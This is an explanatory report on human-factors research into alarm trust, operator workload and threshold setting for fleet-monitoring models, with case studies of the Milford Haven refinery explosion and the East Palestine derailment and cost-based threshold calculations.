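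*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in a journal in 2007) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, one making only false alarms and the other only misses. Over 80 trials, half of them with a failure, the false-alarm aid gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, while the miss-prone aid caught 8 failures and missed 32.

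Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid raised an alarm, participants responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41). With the aid prone to false alarms, participants took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, longer than people with no aid (0.91). Participants using this aid still reported 93% of the true alarms as failures, so they seem to have checked before agreeing. They wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

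The false alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's argument doesn't predict. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, students with the false-alarm aid steered worse than those with a perfect aid or none. They were apparently watching the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure, so they could always trust its silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lead people to think of the aid as often wrong.

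The students may instead have glanced at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm that was very likely to come, since the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the early glances didn't lead to quicker decisions. Unlike the students, operators at setting A have no reason to prepare for a false alarm, because a healthy gearbox raises one only about once in three years.

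Manzey and colleagues found no such drop in reliance. In their experiment where participants could not check containers, everyone in the three groups with the most trustworthy green lights let green-lit containers pass, although the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 50% across these groups. Misses had a strong effect when participants could check. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share of green-lit containers they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With a third task to do, participants checked only about 9%, so busy people may keep relying on a system whose misses would make less busy people suspicious.

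Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that an alarm system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task done at the same time. They concluded that systems prone to misses do enough harm to justify extra false alarms. Which error does more harm evidently depends on the task and on how often each error occurs, so neither result is enough to set a fleet's alarm threshold.

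When a model monitoring a fleet raises no alarm, it is almost always correct, even at a high threshold. Of roughly 3.6 million asset-days a year without an alarm, only 20 involve a missed fault at setting A and only 100 at setting C. It seems more natural for operators to judge the model by the number of failures that come without warning, which is five times as high at setting C, than by the percentage of silent days that are correct. If they used the percentage, they would rely on the silence equally at both settings.

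### Why 70% reliability is not a design rule

Designers often quote about 70% as the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who pooled 16 studies with 35 comparisons of people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2 according to whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to reliability, the share of all cases in which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

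Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough for a controller's main display. They dropped several of the original studies, mostly for lacking a proper comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect instead of scoring only its statistical significance. Their fitted line, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, reached zero benefit at 65% reliability. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

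The crossing point also depends on very few experiments. All nine comparisons in which the aid made things worse came from two studies, one of which is the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The same research group ran both studies, using similar simulated flight tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point to calculate.

Precision doesn't give a better cut-off in these data, because Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one visual search experiment, students did much better with an aid even though only 23% of its alarms were true, while the false-alarm aid in the gauge experiment did harm even though 56% of its alarms were true. An aid that narrows down where to look can evidently be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as looking is quick.

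A more basic problem with applying the 70% figure to a fleet is that reliability depends on which cases are counted. The gearbox model at setting A is wrong on about 3,670 of 3.65 million asset-days a year, so its reliability is 99.9%, although only one alarm in 21 is true. A model that never raised an alarm would be wrong on only 200 asset-days and would score even higher. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the air traffic tool. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly left alone, and below the interval when they counted none. A 70% target for a fleet would therefore have to specify which cases count, and little evidence would then support that number.

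### Whether distrust spreads from one asset to another

Operators at a fleet desk receive alarms about many machines, so a bad alarm record on one machine could affect how they respond to alarms about the rest. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish two responses using the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control performs badly. A driver with component-specific trust loses confidence only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also starts to doubt the car's other automatic systems.

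Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants behaved as if they were equally reliable. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, list the weaknesses of the original work: the sample was small and came from one university, and with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

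Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, with one imperfect aid and three perfect ones. They removed the flying task and had the imperfect aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) report that information about the aids and feedback on their results improved overall performance in a four-gauge task, but participants still treated the 70% and 100% reliable aids largely as one system. Publishing alarm precision for each asset type may therefore help operators without leading them to judge each type entirely separately.

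*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was either 70% reliable or perfect, depending on the group, and the other seven were always perfect. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) describes an eight-gauge task of this kind in which both false alarms and misses by the unreliable aid reduced people's dependence on the seven perfect ones. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did.

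Rice and colleagues then looked for the effect outside the laboratory task. In two online surveys, they asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 others to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake or that the fuel warning had come on with the tank almost full. They reported less trust in the plane's or car's devices, including unrelated ones, than participants who read the same story without the fault. Those who felt most negative about failing devices lost the most trust. However, the surveys cover imagined journeys by passengers and drivers, and people who answer alarms for a living might behave differently.

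Not every experiment finds that a loss of trust in one automated aid spreads to others. For a 2023 master's thesis, participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the automation in one task became less reliable, trust in it fell but trust in the others didn't. The thesis is weak evidence because a programming fault in another of the tasks compromised the results, but it fits the idea that people judge aids as a group when they look alike, as a row of gauges does, and separately when they don't.

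A fleet desk often looks more like the row of gauges. If one model covers gearboxes and transformers, their alarms arrive in one list, in the same format and under the same name. In Setting A, described earlier, precision was 4.7% for gearbox alarms, 0.25% for transformer alarms and 2.5% for the whole list. An operator who judged every alarm by the list's overall precision would trust gearbox alarms about half as much as their own precision warrants, and transformer alarms ten times too much. Shared sounds could have a similar effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control over West Africa, warns that if a conflict alarm is often false and sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those other alarms too.

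Giving each asset type its own list, with that list's precision at the top, would be a reasonable precaution, but the experiments don't show that it works.

Some spread of distrust is also justified on a fleet, because a single model can make the same mistake on every asset, for instance after a bad software update or in unusual cold. An operator who sees a burst of false gearbox alarms on a freezing morning has good reason to be more careful with the transformer alarms as well. In the laboratory, each gauge had its own aid, so one aid's errors carried no information about the others.

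Full component-specific trust isn't possible with thousands of assets. The gearbox desk at setting A receives 3,830 alarms a year from 10,000 gearboxes, so most gearboxes raise none, and an operator can't learn the record of each one. Operators have to group assets, perhaps by site, manufacturer or age. It matters in practice whether those groups match real differences in precision, but experiments with two, four or eight gauges can't show this. No experiment appears to have tested how people learn from alarms on thousands of assets. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) come closest in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, where they study trust in a robot swarm when some of its robots degrade. But the robots in a swarm coordinate with one another, so judging them as a unit makes more sense than it does for gearboxes that fail one at a time.

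### Why operators seldom learn that they ignored a true alarm

The laboratory participants got feedback on their decisions, which fleet operators mostly lack. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the answer was right. Manzey and colleagues sounded a buzzer after every wrong decision, but only during 100 practice containers. By the end of practice, most participants could estimate the system's hits and errors quite accurately, and the researchers then showed them the exact numbers.

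Whether operators at a fleet desk learn if an alarm was correct depends on how they respond to it. If they act on it, a crew inspects the gearbox and someone eventually learns whether it was damaged. If they ignore it, the gearbox keeps running, possibly for months even if the alarm was true. A routine service may replace the worn part before it breaks, so no failure shows that ignoring the alarm was a mistake. If the gearbox does fail, the repair record may omit the earlier alarm, and the operator who closed it may have been on a different shift or left the company.

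Distrust caused by early bad luck can then become permanent. At setting A, there is a 38% chance that the first 20 alarms an operator handles are all false (0.953 multiplied by itself 20 times). An operator who stops ordering inspections at that point will not discover the true alarms that would have changed their mind. Someone whose first few alarms happen to be true will keep ordering inspections and soon learn that most alarms are false. Undeserved distrust therefore tends to last longer than undeserved trust, and a group of operators can end up trusting a model less than its record warrants even if each of them learns sensibly.

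The same gap hides improvements. If the developers retrain the model and precision rises from 4.7% to 28%, operators who still act on the alarms will notice within weeks of the inspection results coming in, while those who had stopped acting on them will notice only that the list of alarms is shorter.

If the desk shares inspection results, operators can learn from each other's inspections as well as their own. They can also pass on a bad opinion of the alarms without any inspection results to support it. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams of humans and AI about how trust and distrust spread between team members. Interviews can show how people think trust and distrust spread, but not how much this changes their response to alarms.

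The direct remedy is to have crews inspect some of the alarms that operators ignored and tell the operators what they found. At setting A, a random sample of 21 ignored alarms would contain one real fault on average. Offshore, finding that fault could take 21 boat trips, unless crews fit the checks into visits they are already making.

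## Setting how many alarms one person can handle

Even an operator who trusts every alarm can answer only a limited number. Long before fleet desks existed, process plants settled on a limit of about one alarm every ten minutes, which engineers still quote. It limits how often alarms arrive, but not how long each one takes or how many are worth answering.

### Where the limit of one alarm per ten minutes comes from

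On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Pumps had been feeding liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. According to HSE, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. Its investigators found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries* (Hunter, Henderson and Embrey, 2015) notes that the investigators also criticised how the system prioritised alarms. Even an operator who had kept up with the list would have struggled to tell which alarms mattered.

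HSE then sponsored a review of alarm systems in the chemical and power industries, which Bransby and Jenkinson published in 1998. A year later EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, published a guide usually called EEMUA 191. It recommends that an operator receive, on average, no more than one alarm per ten minutes during normal operation and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after an upset.

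The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the limits in the guide's 2007 edition with figures from working plants, supplied by the software company Matrikon. Few plants came close to meeting them. A standing alarm is one that stays on because its cause persists.

| | Daily average | Ten-minute average | Ten-minute peak | Standing alarms (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA limit | 144 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
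| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 6 | 220 | 50 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 9 | 180 | 100 |
| Power | 2,000 | 8 | 350 | 65 |
| Other industries | 900 | 5 | 180 | 35 |

The figures are rough (for example, 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 per ten minutes, not 8), but every industry was far over every limit.

ISA-18.2, the American standard on which IEC 62682 builds, uses similar numbers. In its 2016 edition, about one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable and about two is the most an operator can manage. The fourth edition of the British guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has sections on remote control rooms, geographically distributed plant and how field personnel help handle alarms. Those sections are a better starting point than the rate limit for anyone setting up a fleet desk, because an operator can spend 40 minutes on a single gearbox alarm, reading vibration trends and calling the site manager.

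Meeting the limit also doesn't show that operators can respond to the most important alarms. Hunter and colleagues warn that companies often judge an alarm system with software that counts alarms, and that these counts reveal little about where operators get stuck. A plant could average one alarm an hour and still have a critical alarm with a message that operators don't understand.

### How plants remove alarms that need no response

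Plants usually reduce their alarms through rationalisation, in which operators and engineers go through the alarms together and keep only those they can justify. On a wind farm, they might treat an alarm for high gearbox oil temperature like this:

1. **Count the alarms.** The team ranks alarms by how often they sounded over several months. It finds that the oil temperature alarm sounds 50 times a week, mostly on the same six turbines.
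2. **Define the response.** The team writes down what the operator should do, what will happen if nobody does it, and how long the operator has. Here the operator should reduce the turbine's power within an hour to protect the gearbox. If nobody could name a response, the team would move the signal to a log or an engineer's report.
3. **Set the limit.** The alarm has to sound early enough for the operator to finish the response, but not so early that normal running sets it off.
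4. **Set the priority.** This depends on how bad the consequence is and how little time there is. EEMUA recommends making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, whereas the plants in the Energy Institute's comparison had 35% in the high category.
5. **Add suppression rules.** The alarm stays silent while a turbine is stopped for maintenance, and it doesn't repeat every few seconds when the temperature hovers around the limit.
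6. **Record the reasons and count again.** Without a record, the next engineer can't tell a deliberate limit from an accidental one.

The counting step matters because a few alarms often cause most of the load. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of standing alarms fell from 30 to 8, but the alarm rate fell by only 26%, to about seven per ten minutes. If the company had silenced only those nine alarms, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5 per ten minutes.

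For critical alarms, Hunter and colleagues propose a closer review based on EEMUA's guide. A reviewer spends around 15 minutes per alarm checking 35 statements about whether the operator can notice the alarm, keep track of it among later ones, diagnose the cause, plan a response and carry it out. A prototype trial with three British sites was enough to improve the questions, but not to show that operators respond better after a review.

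One rule can produce the alarms for every asset of a type, so a fleet desk can review that rule in 15 minutes. Reviewing the alarm on each of 10,000 machines separately would take 2,500 hours at the same pace. The team still has to check whether the response is the same everywhere, because a technician can inspect a gearbox near the harbour the same afternoon but not one four hours away by boat.

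Removing alarms can also remove useful information. In 1989, Sanquist and Fujita tested a display that cut the number of alarms by 80% and colour-coded the rest. With it, operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control than with a conventional display. Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the operators might have been diagnosing the problem more thoroughly. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, think it more likely that operators had lost signals they used to follow what the plant was doing and had to search for that information. Because the display changed both the colours and the number of alarms, the test can't show which change caused the difference. A sensible precaution is to take unnecessary alarms off the operator's list but leave them one click away in the asset's history.

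### Whether volume or false alarms cause neglect

When a plant removes false alarms, its operators get fewer alarms and a larger share of true ones. If they then respond better, either change could be the reason. Stanton and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two effects.

In one experiment, 45 people were divided into nine groups of five. Messages from a real power plant, such as one about faulty turbine oil pressure, scrolled down a screen, and participants had to identify each as one of four target alarms or as a non-target. The messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. Between messages, participants judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, to imitate the other work of a control room.

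Message rate affected how well participants detected targets, but the share of targets did not. Detection was worse at one message per second than at one every four or eight seconds, and the two slower rates did not differ significantly. Performance on the rotated figures stayed about the same throughout. Stanton and colleagues concluded that designers should put more effort into defining and presenting alarms well than into blocking alarms that have already gone off.

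This is good evidence that people miss things when messages arrive very fast. The rate at Milford Haven, one every 2.4 seconds, fell between the experiment's fastest and middle rates. But even the slowest rate was 75 messages per ten minutes, so the experiment didn't test EEMUA's limit of one. Stanton and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a single best rate, because it depends on the messages, the operator's skill and the other work. They cite a more realistic study by Hollywell and Marshall, who found that control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute if they had nothing else to do.

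The experiment is much weaker evidence that false alarms don't matter. It compared only 15 people at each share of targets, and the shares covered a narrow range. More importantly, the non-targets weren't false alarms in the usual sense. Participants could recognise them by reading them, so they never saw a message identical to a target turn out to be wrong. An operator monitoring a gearbox can't tell a false alarm from the message alone, because it is the same whether the bearing is worn or the cable is loose.

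The chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to that situation. Judging by its detection rates, the group whose alarms had 10% precision received about 2.5 alarms a minute, and the group whose alarms had 90% precision received about 4.4. Yet when nobody could check the containers, the group with fewer alarms ignored most of them and the other group ignored almost none, so alarm volume can't have been the cause.

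A gas plant explosion at Longford, Australia, in 1998 supports the same conclusion. It killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. The Energy Institute reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, and suggests that they had little choice at 300 to 400 a day. But that is only about a quarter of the average for petrochemical plants in its own comparison. Hunter and colleagues mention that the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits, which is a more convincing reason. Many of its alarms would then have been correct but signalled a condition that everyone had accepted. During one incident, though, the plant produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, too many for anyone to handle properly, whatever their quality.

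Too many alarms and too many false alarms therefore seem to cause different kinds of neglect. Operators don't get to some alarms when there are too many, but when too many are false or pointless, they see an alarm and choose to ignore it. More staff will help with the first problem but may do little for the second.

A desk can easily meet EEMUA's limit even when most of its alarms are false. The fleet of 10,000 gearboxes at setting A raises about ten alarms a day, and 95% of them are false. Ten is only 7% of the 144 a day that EEMUA allows one operator, so an auditor who checked only the alarm rate would miss the problem.

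### How many operators a desk needs

The number of operators kept busy by alarms is roughly the number of alarms per hour times the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. Six alarms an hour, which is EEMUA's limit, at eight minutes each take 48 minutes, or 80% of one operator's time. At 30 minutes each, the same six alarms would keep three operators busy all the time. The time per alarm should include reading the data, calling the site and writing up the case. A desk's staff can get this figure from their own log or by timing a few dozen cases.

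The average workload is only a minimum, because alarms don't arrive at regular intervals. If three come together, two have to wait. The standard queueing formula for one operator who takes alarms in order is:

average wait = s × ((b + 1) ÷ (2 × (1 − u)) − 1)

Here s is the average handling time per alarm, in minutes, u is the share of time the operator is busy, and b is the number of alarms that arrive together. The formula assumes that groups arrive at random and that handling times vary widely, with many short cases and a few long ones. At eight minutes per alarm, with alarms arriving one at a time, the average wait is 8 × (2 ÷ 0.4 − 1) = 32 minutes. The table shows the average wait for other handling times and for alarms that arrive in groups of five, all at an average of six alarms an hour.

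| Minutes per alarm | Share of time busy | Average wait, arriving singly | Average wait, in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 32 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour 21 minutes | 4 hours 21 minutes |

If an operator spends nine minutes on each alarm instead of eight, alarms wait more than twice as long. Waits grow even more when alarms arrive in groups, as they can when extreme cold affects a fleet.

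When alarms arrive one at a time and each takes eight minutes to handle, adding a second operator cuts the average wait from 32 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each operator would be busy only 40% of the time, which a manager might mistake for overstaffing. The second position is expensive because covering it around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Sharing it with another desk that is busy at different times may provide most of the benefit for less money.

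Sorting alarms by priority changes which ones wait longer but doesn't reduce the average wait. Suppose half of the eight-minute alarms are urgent and the operator always takes those first. Urgent alarms then wait about 11 minutes on average, and the others about 53. This works well if the others can wait. An hour makes no difference for a gearbox that can run for months, but an overheating wheel bearing on a train can fail within an hour, and in 2023 one did while the only analyst on duty was dealing with more urgent alerts.

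### What went wrong at East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated and failed. Thirty-eight of its 149 cars left the track, including 11 tank cars carrying hazardous materials. The evacuation affected about 2,100 residents and lasted five days.

The railway used infrared detectors beside the track to catch such bearings. The detectors measured the temperature of each passing bearing and compared it with the air temperature. A healthy bearing runs about 20 to 25°F hotter than the air. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) sets out the company's rules at the time.

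| What the detectors measured | Type of alert | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200°F above air temperature | Absolute | Train crew by radio, and the desk |
| 170 to 200°F above air temperature | Non-critical | Desk only |
| 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the axle | Non-critical | Desk only |
| A rising trend over several detectors (code 853) | Non-critical | Desk only |
| A sudden jump at one detector (code 953) | Non-critical | Desk only |

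One analyst staffed the desk, working a 12-hour shift from home and monitoring alerts from the whole network. *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that he had no formal meal or toilet breaks. He told federal investigators that he would run to get his lunch and hurry back.

At 7:47 pm the bearing was 38°F above air temperature, higher than normal but within the range it had shown all afternoon. At 8:13, at Salem, it was 103°F above, and the system sent the desk a 953 alert. The analyst was dividing his attention between three absolute alerts on other trains and did not notice the 953 alert. The next detector, at East Palestine, recorded 253°F above air temperature at 8:52:45. The crew heard the radio alarm 34 seconds later, when the engineer was already slowing for a red signal. The train derailed about a minute after that.

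Norfolk Southern's procedures were as much of a problem as the missed alert. After a 953 alert, the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. The procedures set no deadline for these steps and didn't require anyone to stop the train or inspect the bearing. They also didn't specify what the operations centre should do with the email or provide for passing an unanswered alert to somebody else. The Los Angeles Times goes further and reports that a single elevated reading would have led to no action. The written procedure did include a call to the crew, but the crew would have been free to carry on.

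A second analyst would probably have noticed the alert, but that might not have stopped the train. The Federal Railroad Administration lists the staffing level as a possible contributing factor, and the queueing arithmetic supports this. One analyst was handling alerts in order of priority, so the low-priority alert waited. At least four alerts needed attention at about the same time, well within the ten that EEMUA allows in the first ten minutes of an upset. The analyst was busy, and nothing in the agency's account suggests that he had learned to distrust 953 alerts.

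A stricter rule would have helped only if someone had seen the alert, or if the system had radioed it straight to the crew. The agency thinks a crew required to stop after the 953 alert might have found the failing bearing. Bearings are sealed, and overheating often leaves no visible sign, but a security camera near the track at Salem filmed fire and sparks coming from this one as it passed.

That video also shows that the temperature reading badly understated the danger, because the bearing was visibly burning when the detector measured it at 103°F above air temperature. Tests after the accident found the detector working as designed, so the low reading came from the limits of the design, not from a fault or poor calibration. If the reading had passed 200°F at Salem, the crew would have received a radio warning about 40 minutes before the derailment, no matter what the analyst was doing.

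The next detector, at East Palestine, was 19 miles past Salem's, which gave the bearing time to fail. About 15 miles past Salem, at New Waterford, another security camera filmed the bearing glowing at 8:46. A detector there would probably have triggered an absolute alert, giving the crew about eight minutes' warning instead of one.

### How railways have changed their thresholds since

Norfolk Southern had two people on the desk by June 2024 and was aiming for three, according to the Los Angeles Times. Adding the second person makes the most difference, based on the queueing figures above.

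Changing the thresholds was harder. In March 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration advised railways to review the temperatures at which they inspect bearings and to consider analysing trends in real time. This was only advice, because the agency doesn't regulate the detectors. According to Trains' *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*, the agency also said it was "likely not appropriate" to let a train carrying hazardous materials continue without restrictions after a hot bearing alert.

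The industry's own rule changed in July 2025. Railways must now take a car out of service at a detector reading of 170°F instead of 200°F, if they confirm that the bearing is hotter than others, according to *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026), a fact sheet from the Association of American Railroads. The confirmation is meant to limit false alarms, since a sound bearing can get very hot on a sunny day. A bearing also counts as overheated if it is 95°F hotter than the other one on its axle, a stricter limit than the 115°F difference that triggered Norfolk Southern's alert in 2023.

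Neither limit would have caught the bearing at Salem. It read 103°F above the air temperature, far below the 170°F limit. If the other bearing on the axle was running normally, the difference between them was only about 80°F. The reading stood out because it had risen 65°F since the previous detector, and only a rule about trends can detect that.

Each large railway used to have its own trend rules. AAR reports that all six of the largest now also run a common algorithm and have agreed to share its alerts. That could help when a car moves from one railway to another, and it gives every desk a second algorithm to check against its own. But Norfolk Southern's trend rule did detect the jump in 2023, and the problem was that the rule required so little action afterwards. AAR's fact sheet doesn't specify what a railway has to do when the common algorithm raises an alert, or how many of those alerts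 are false.

Congress may also require detectors to be closer together. In May 2026 a House committee added a rail safety bill to a larger transport bill and approved the larger bill (Progressive Railroading, *House T&I committee approves BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). The voluntary industry average is 25 miles between detectors, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary. The House bill would require an average of 15 miles on the main routes it covers, or 20 miles on routes that also have acoustic detectors, which listen for damaged bearings (American Public Transportation Association, 2026). Railways would have three years to comply after the government issued its final rule. Smaller railways may struggle with the cost (Minnesota Department of Transportation, *Wayside Detector System Study*, 2026).

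An average spacing still allows long gaps between detectors. The last detector before Salem was 11 miles back and the next was 19 miles ahead, an average of 15 miles.

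## Choosing thresholds and the rules that turn scores into alarms

To set a temperature limit for wheel bearings, a railway has to decide how many trains it is willing to stop unnecessarily to prevent one derailment. If it can estimate the cost of an unnecessary stop and of a missed bearing failure, it can calculate the threshold. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that operators act on every alarm. If they don't, the threshold that looks best when the model is evaluated alone can work badly in practice.

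### The threshold that minimises cost

Let p be the probability that a particular gearbox has a fault. If the desk sends a crew and the gearbox is healthy, it wastes the cost of an inspection, C_false, so the expected waste is (1 − p) × C_false. If the desk leaves the gearbox alone and there is a fault, it loses C_miss, so the expected loss is p × C_miss. Raising an alarm is cheaper when the expected loss is larger than the expected waste, which is when p is above this threshold:

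threshold = C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule for any choice between two predictions. If an inspection costs €2,000 and a missed fault costs €100,000, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 2%. The desk should therefore send a crew to a gearbox with a 3% chance of a fault.

Both costs must be measured against the right decision for the same machine. Suppose an unexpected gearbox failure costs €150,000 in total, and a planned repair costs €48,000 plus the €2,000 inspection. C_miss is then the difference, €100,000, because the company has to repair the gearbox either way. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known set of loan data. In its cost table, refusing a good customer had a cost but refusing a bad one did not, although the bank's cash is the same after any refusal.

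The costs also differ between machines, so one threshold for the whole fleet is a compromise. If inspecting a turbine requires a special boat trip and costs €20,000, the threshold rises to 17%. If a technician is going there anyway, it falls back to 2%.

The rule needs a probability, and a score of 4 standard deviations isn't one. Even a model that reports probabilities may report the wrong ones for the fleet. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them when the base rate of faults changes but healthy and faulty machines each look the same as before. Suppose a model trained on data in which half the cases are faults gives a gearbox a 90% chance of being faulty. In the fleet of 10,000 gearboxes, where about 1 asset-day in 18,000 has a fault, the corrected probability is only 0.05%. The model would have to report 99.7% for the corrected probability to reach 2%.

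According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, users can similarly set the threshold from the cost ratio without further tuning only if the model's probabilities are accurate and its data are representative. The documentation gives the threshold for costs of 1 and 5 as 1/5, whereas Elkan's formula gives 1/6.

A desk without reliable probabilities can still apply the rule by counting. It should keep lowering the threshold as long as more than 2% of the extra alarms are real faults. Moving from setting C to setting B adds 40 real faults and about 328 false alarms, so 11% of the extra alarms are real. Moving from B to A adds another 40 faults but 3,285 false alarms, and only 1.2% are real. The best of the three is therefore B, as the yearly costs confirm:

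| Setting | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €7.3 million | €2.0 million | €9.3 million |
| B | €0.7 million | €6.0 million | €6.7 million |
| C | €0.1 million | €10.0 million | €10.1 million |

Inspecting all of Setting A's alarms is better than ignoring them all, but most of the real faults are among the few hundred alarms with the highest scores. The setting's overall precision of 4.7% doesn't show this concentration.

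### When operators don't act on every alarm

The costs in that table apply only if a crew inspects every gearbox that raises an alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, dropped that assumption. They modelled the operator and the alarm system as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping evidence about the same process. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm system alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best for the operator and the system together, because their combined performance depends heavily on how the operator monitors. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

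In the earlier calculation for the gearbox fleet, operators who acted on alarms in proportion to precision caught the most faults at setting C, the least sensitive one. Other assumptions about operators change the ranking of the settings. This table gives the number of faults operators act on per year.

| How operators respond | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 180 | 140 | 100 |
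| Act in proportion to precision | 8 | 39 | 73 |
| Ignore all alarms if fewer than half are true | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Check alarms perfectly, but at most 1,460 a year | 69 | 140 | 100 |

The last row describes a desk whose staff have time for four thorough checks a day. At setting A they can check only 38% of the alarms, so they find 38% of the detected faults. At setting B they can check every alarm.

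Real operators probably fall between the first two rows. Suppose a company rule makes them act on a fixed share of alarms, whatever their precision, and they respond to the rest in proportion to precision. Setting C catches the most faults when that share is below about 45%, and setting A catches the most when it is higher. A desk can make a similar comparison with its own log. To catch 73 faults at setting A, operators would have to act on at least 41% of the alarms, or about 1,560 a year.

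A strict threshold only partly makes up for a weak response. If operators respond in proportion to precision, setting C costs about €12.7 million a year, B €16.3 million and A €19.5 million. If they act on every alarm, setting B costs only €6.7 million. A company that can get its operators to act on every alarm, or check every one properly, saves far more than it would by choosing the best threshold for operators who don't.

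*Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) tested how a stricter threshold affects people. Students worked in the same simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used, and could not check the alarms. One group had a sensitive system that flagged nearly all the faulty containers, but only 43% of its alarms were true. Another had a stricter system that flagged about three quarters of the faulty containers, and 69% of its alarms were true. The students with the stricter system responded to every alarm and let fewer faulty containers through than the other group, even though their system missed more.

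The result supports the fleet arithmetic, but 30% of the containers were faulty, and each group had only about 15 people. Zirk and colleagues also doubt that many designers would choose a system that misses more faults, because designers could be held responsible for those misses. If a company checks after every failure whether an alarm was missing, but never whether one was ignored, its designers have good reason to prefer setting A.

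A strict threshold may do less harm on a fleet than in the experiment. Each container in the experiment passed the detector only once, but a worn bearing usually gets worse, so its score may pass a higher threshold some weeks later. Zirk and colleagues make the same point about patients whose condition changes over time. The figure of 100 missed faults for setting C is based on one chance to catch each fault, and on a fleet some of those faults would be caught late rather than missed. Whether a late alarm is early enough to help depends on how fast the fault develops.

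### Showing operators how likely an alarm is to be true

A desk can use several thresholds instead of one and show operators which ones a score has passed. Psychologists call this design a likelihood alarm. A red alarm might mean that a fault is very likely, and an amber alarm might mean that it is possible.

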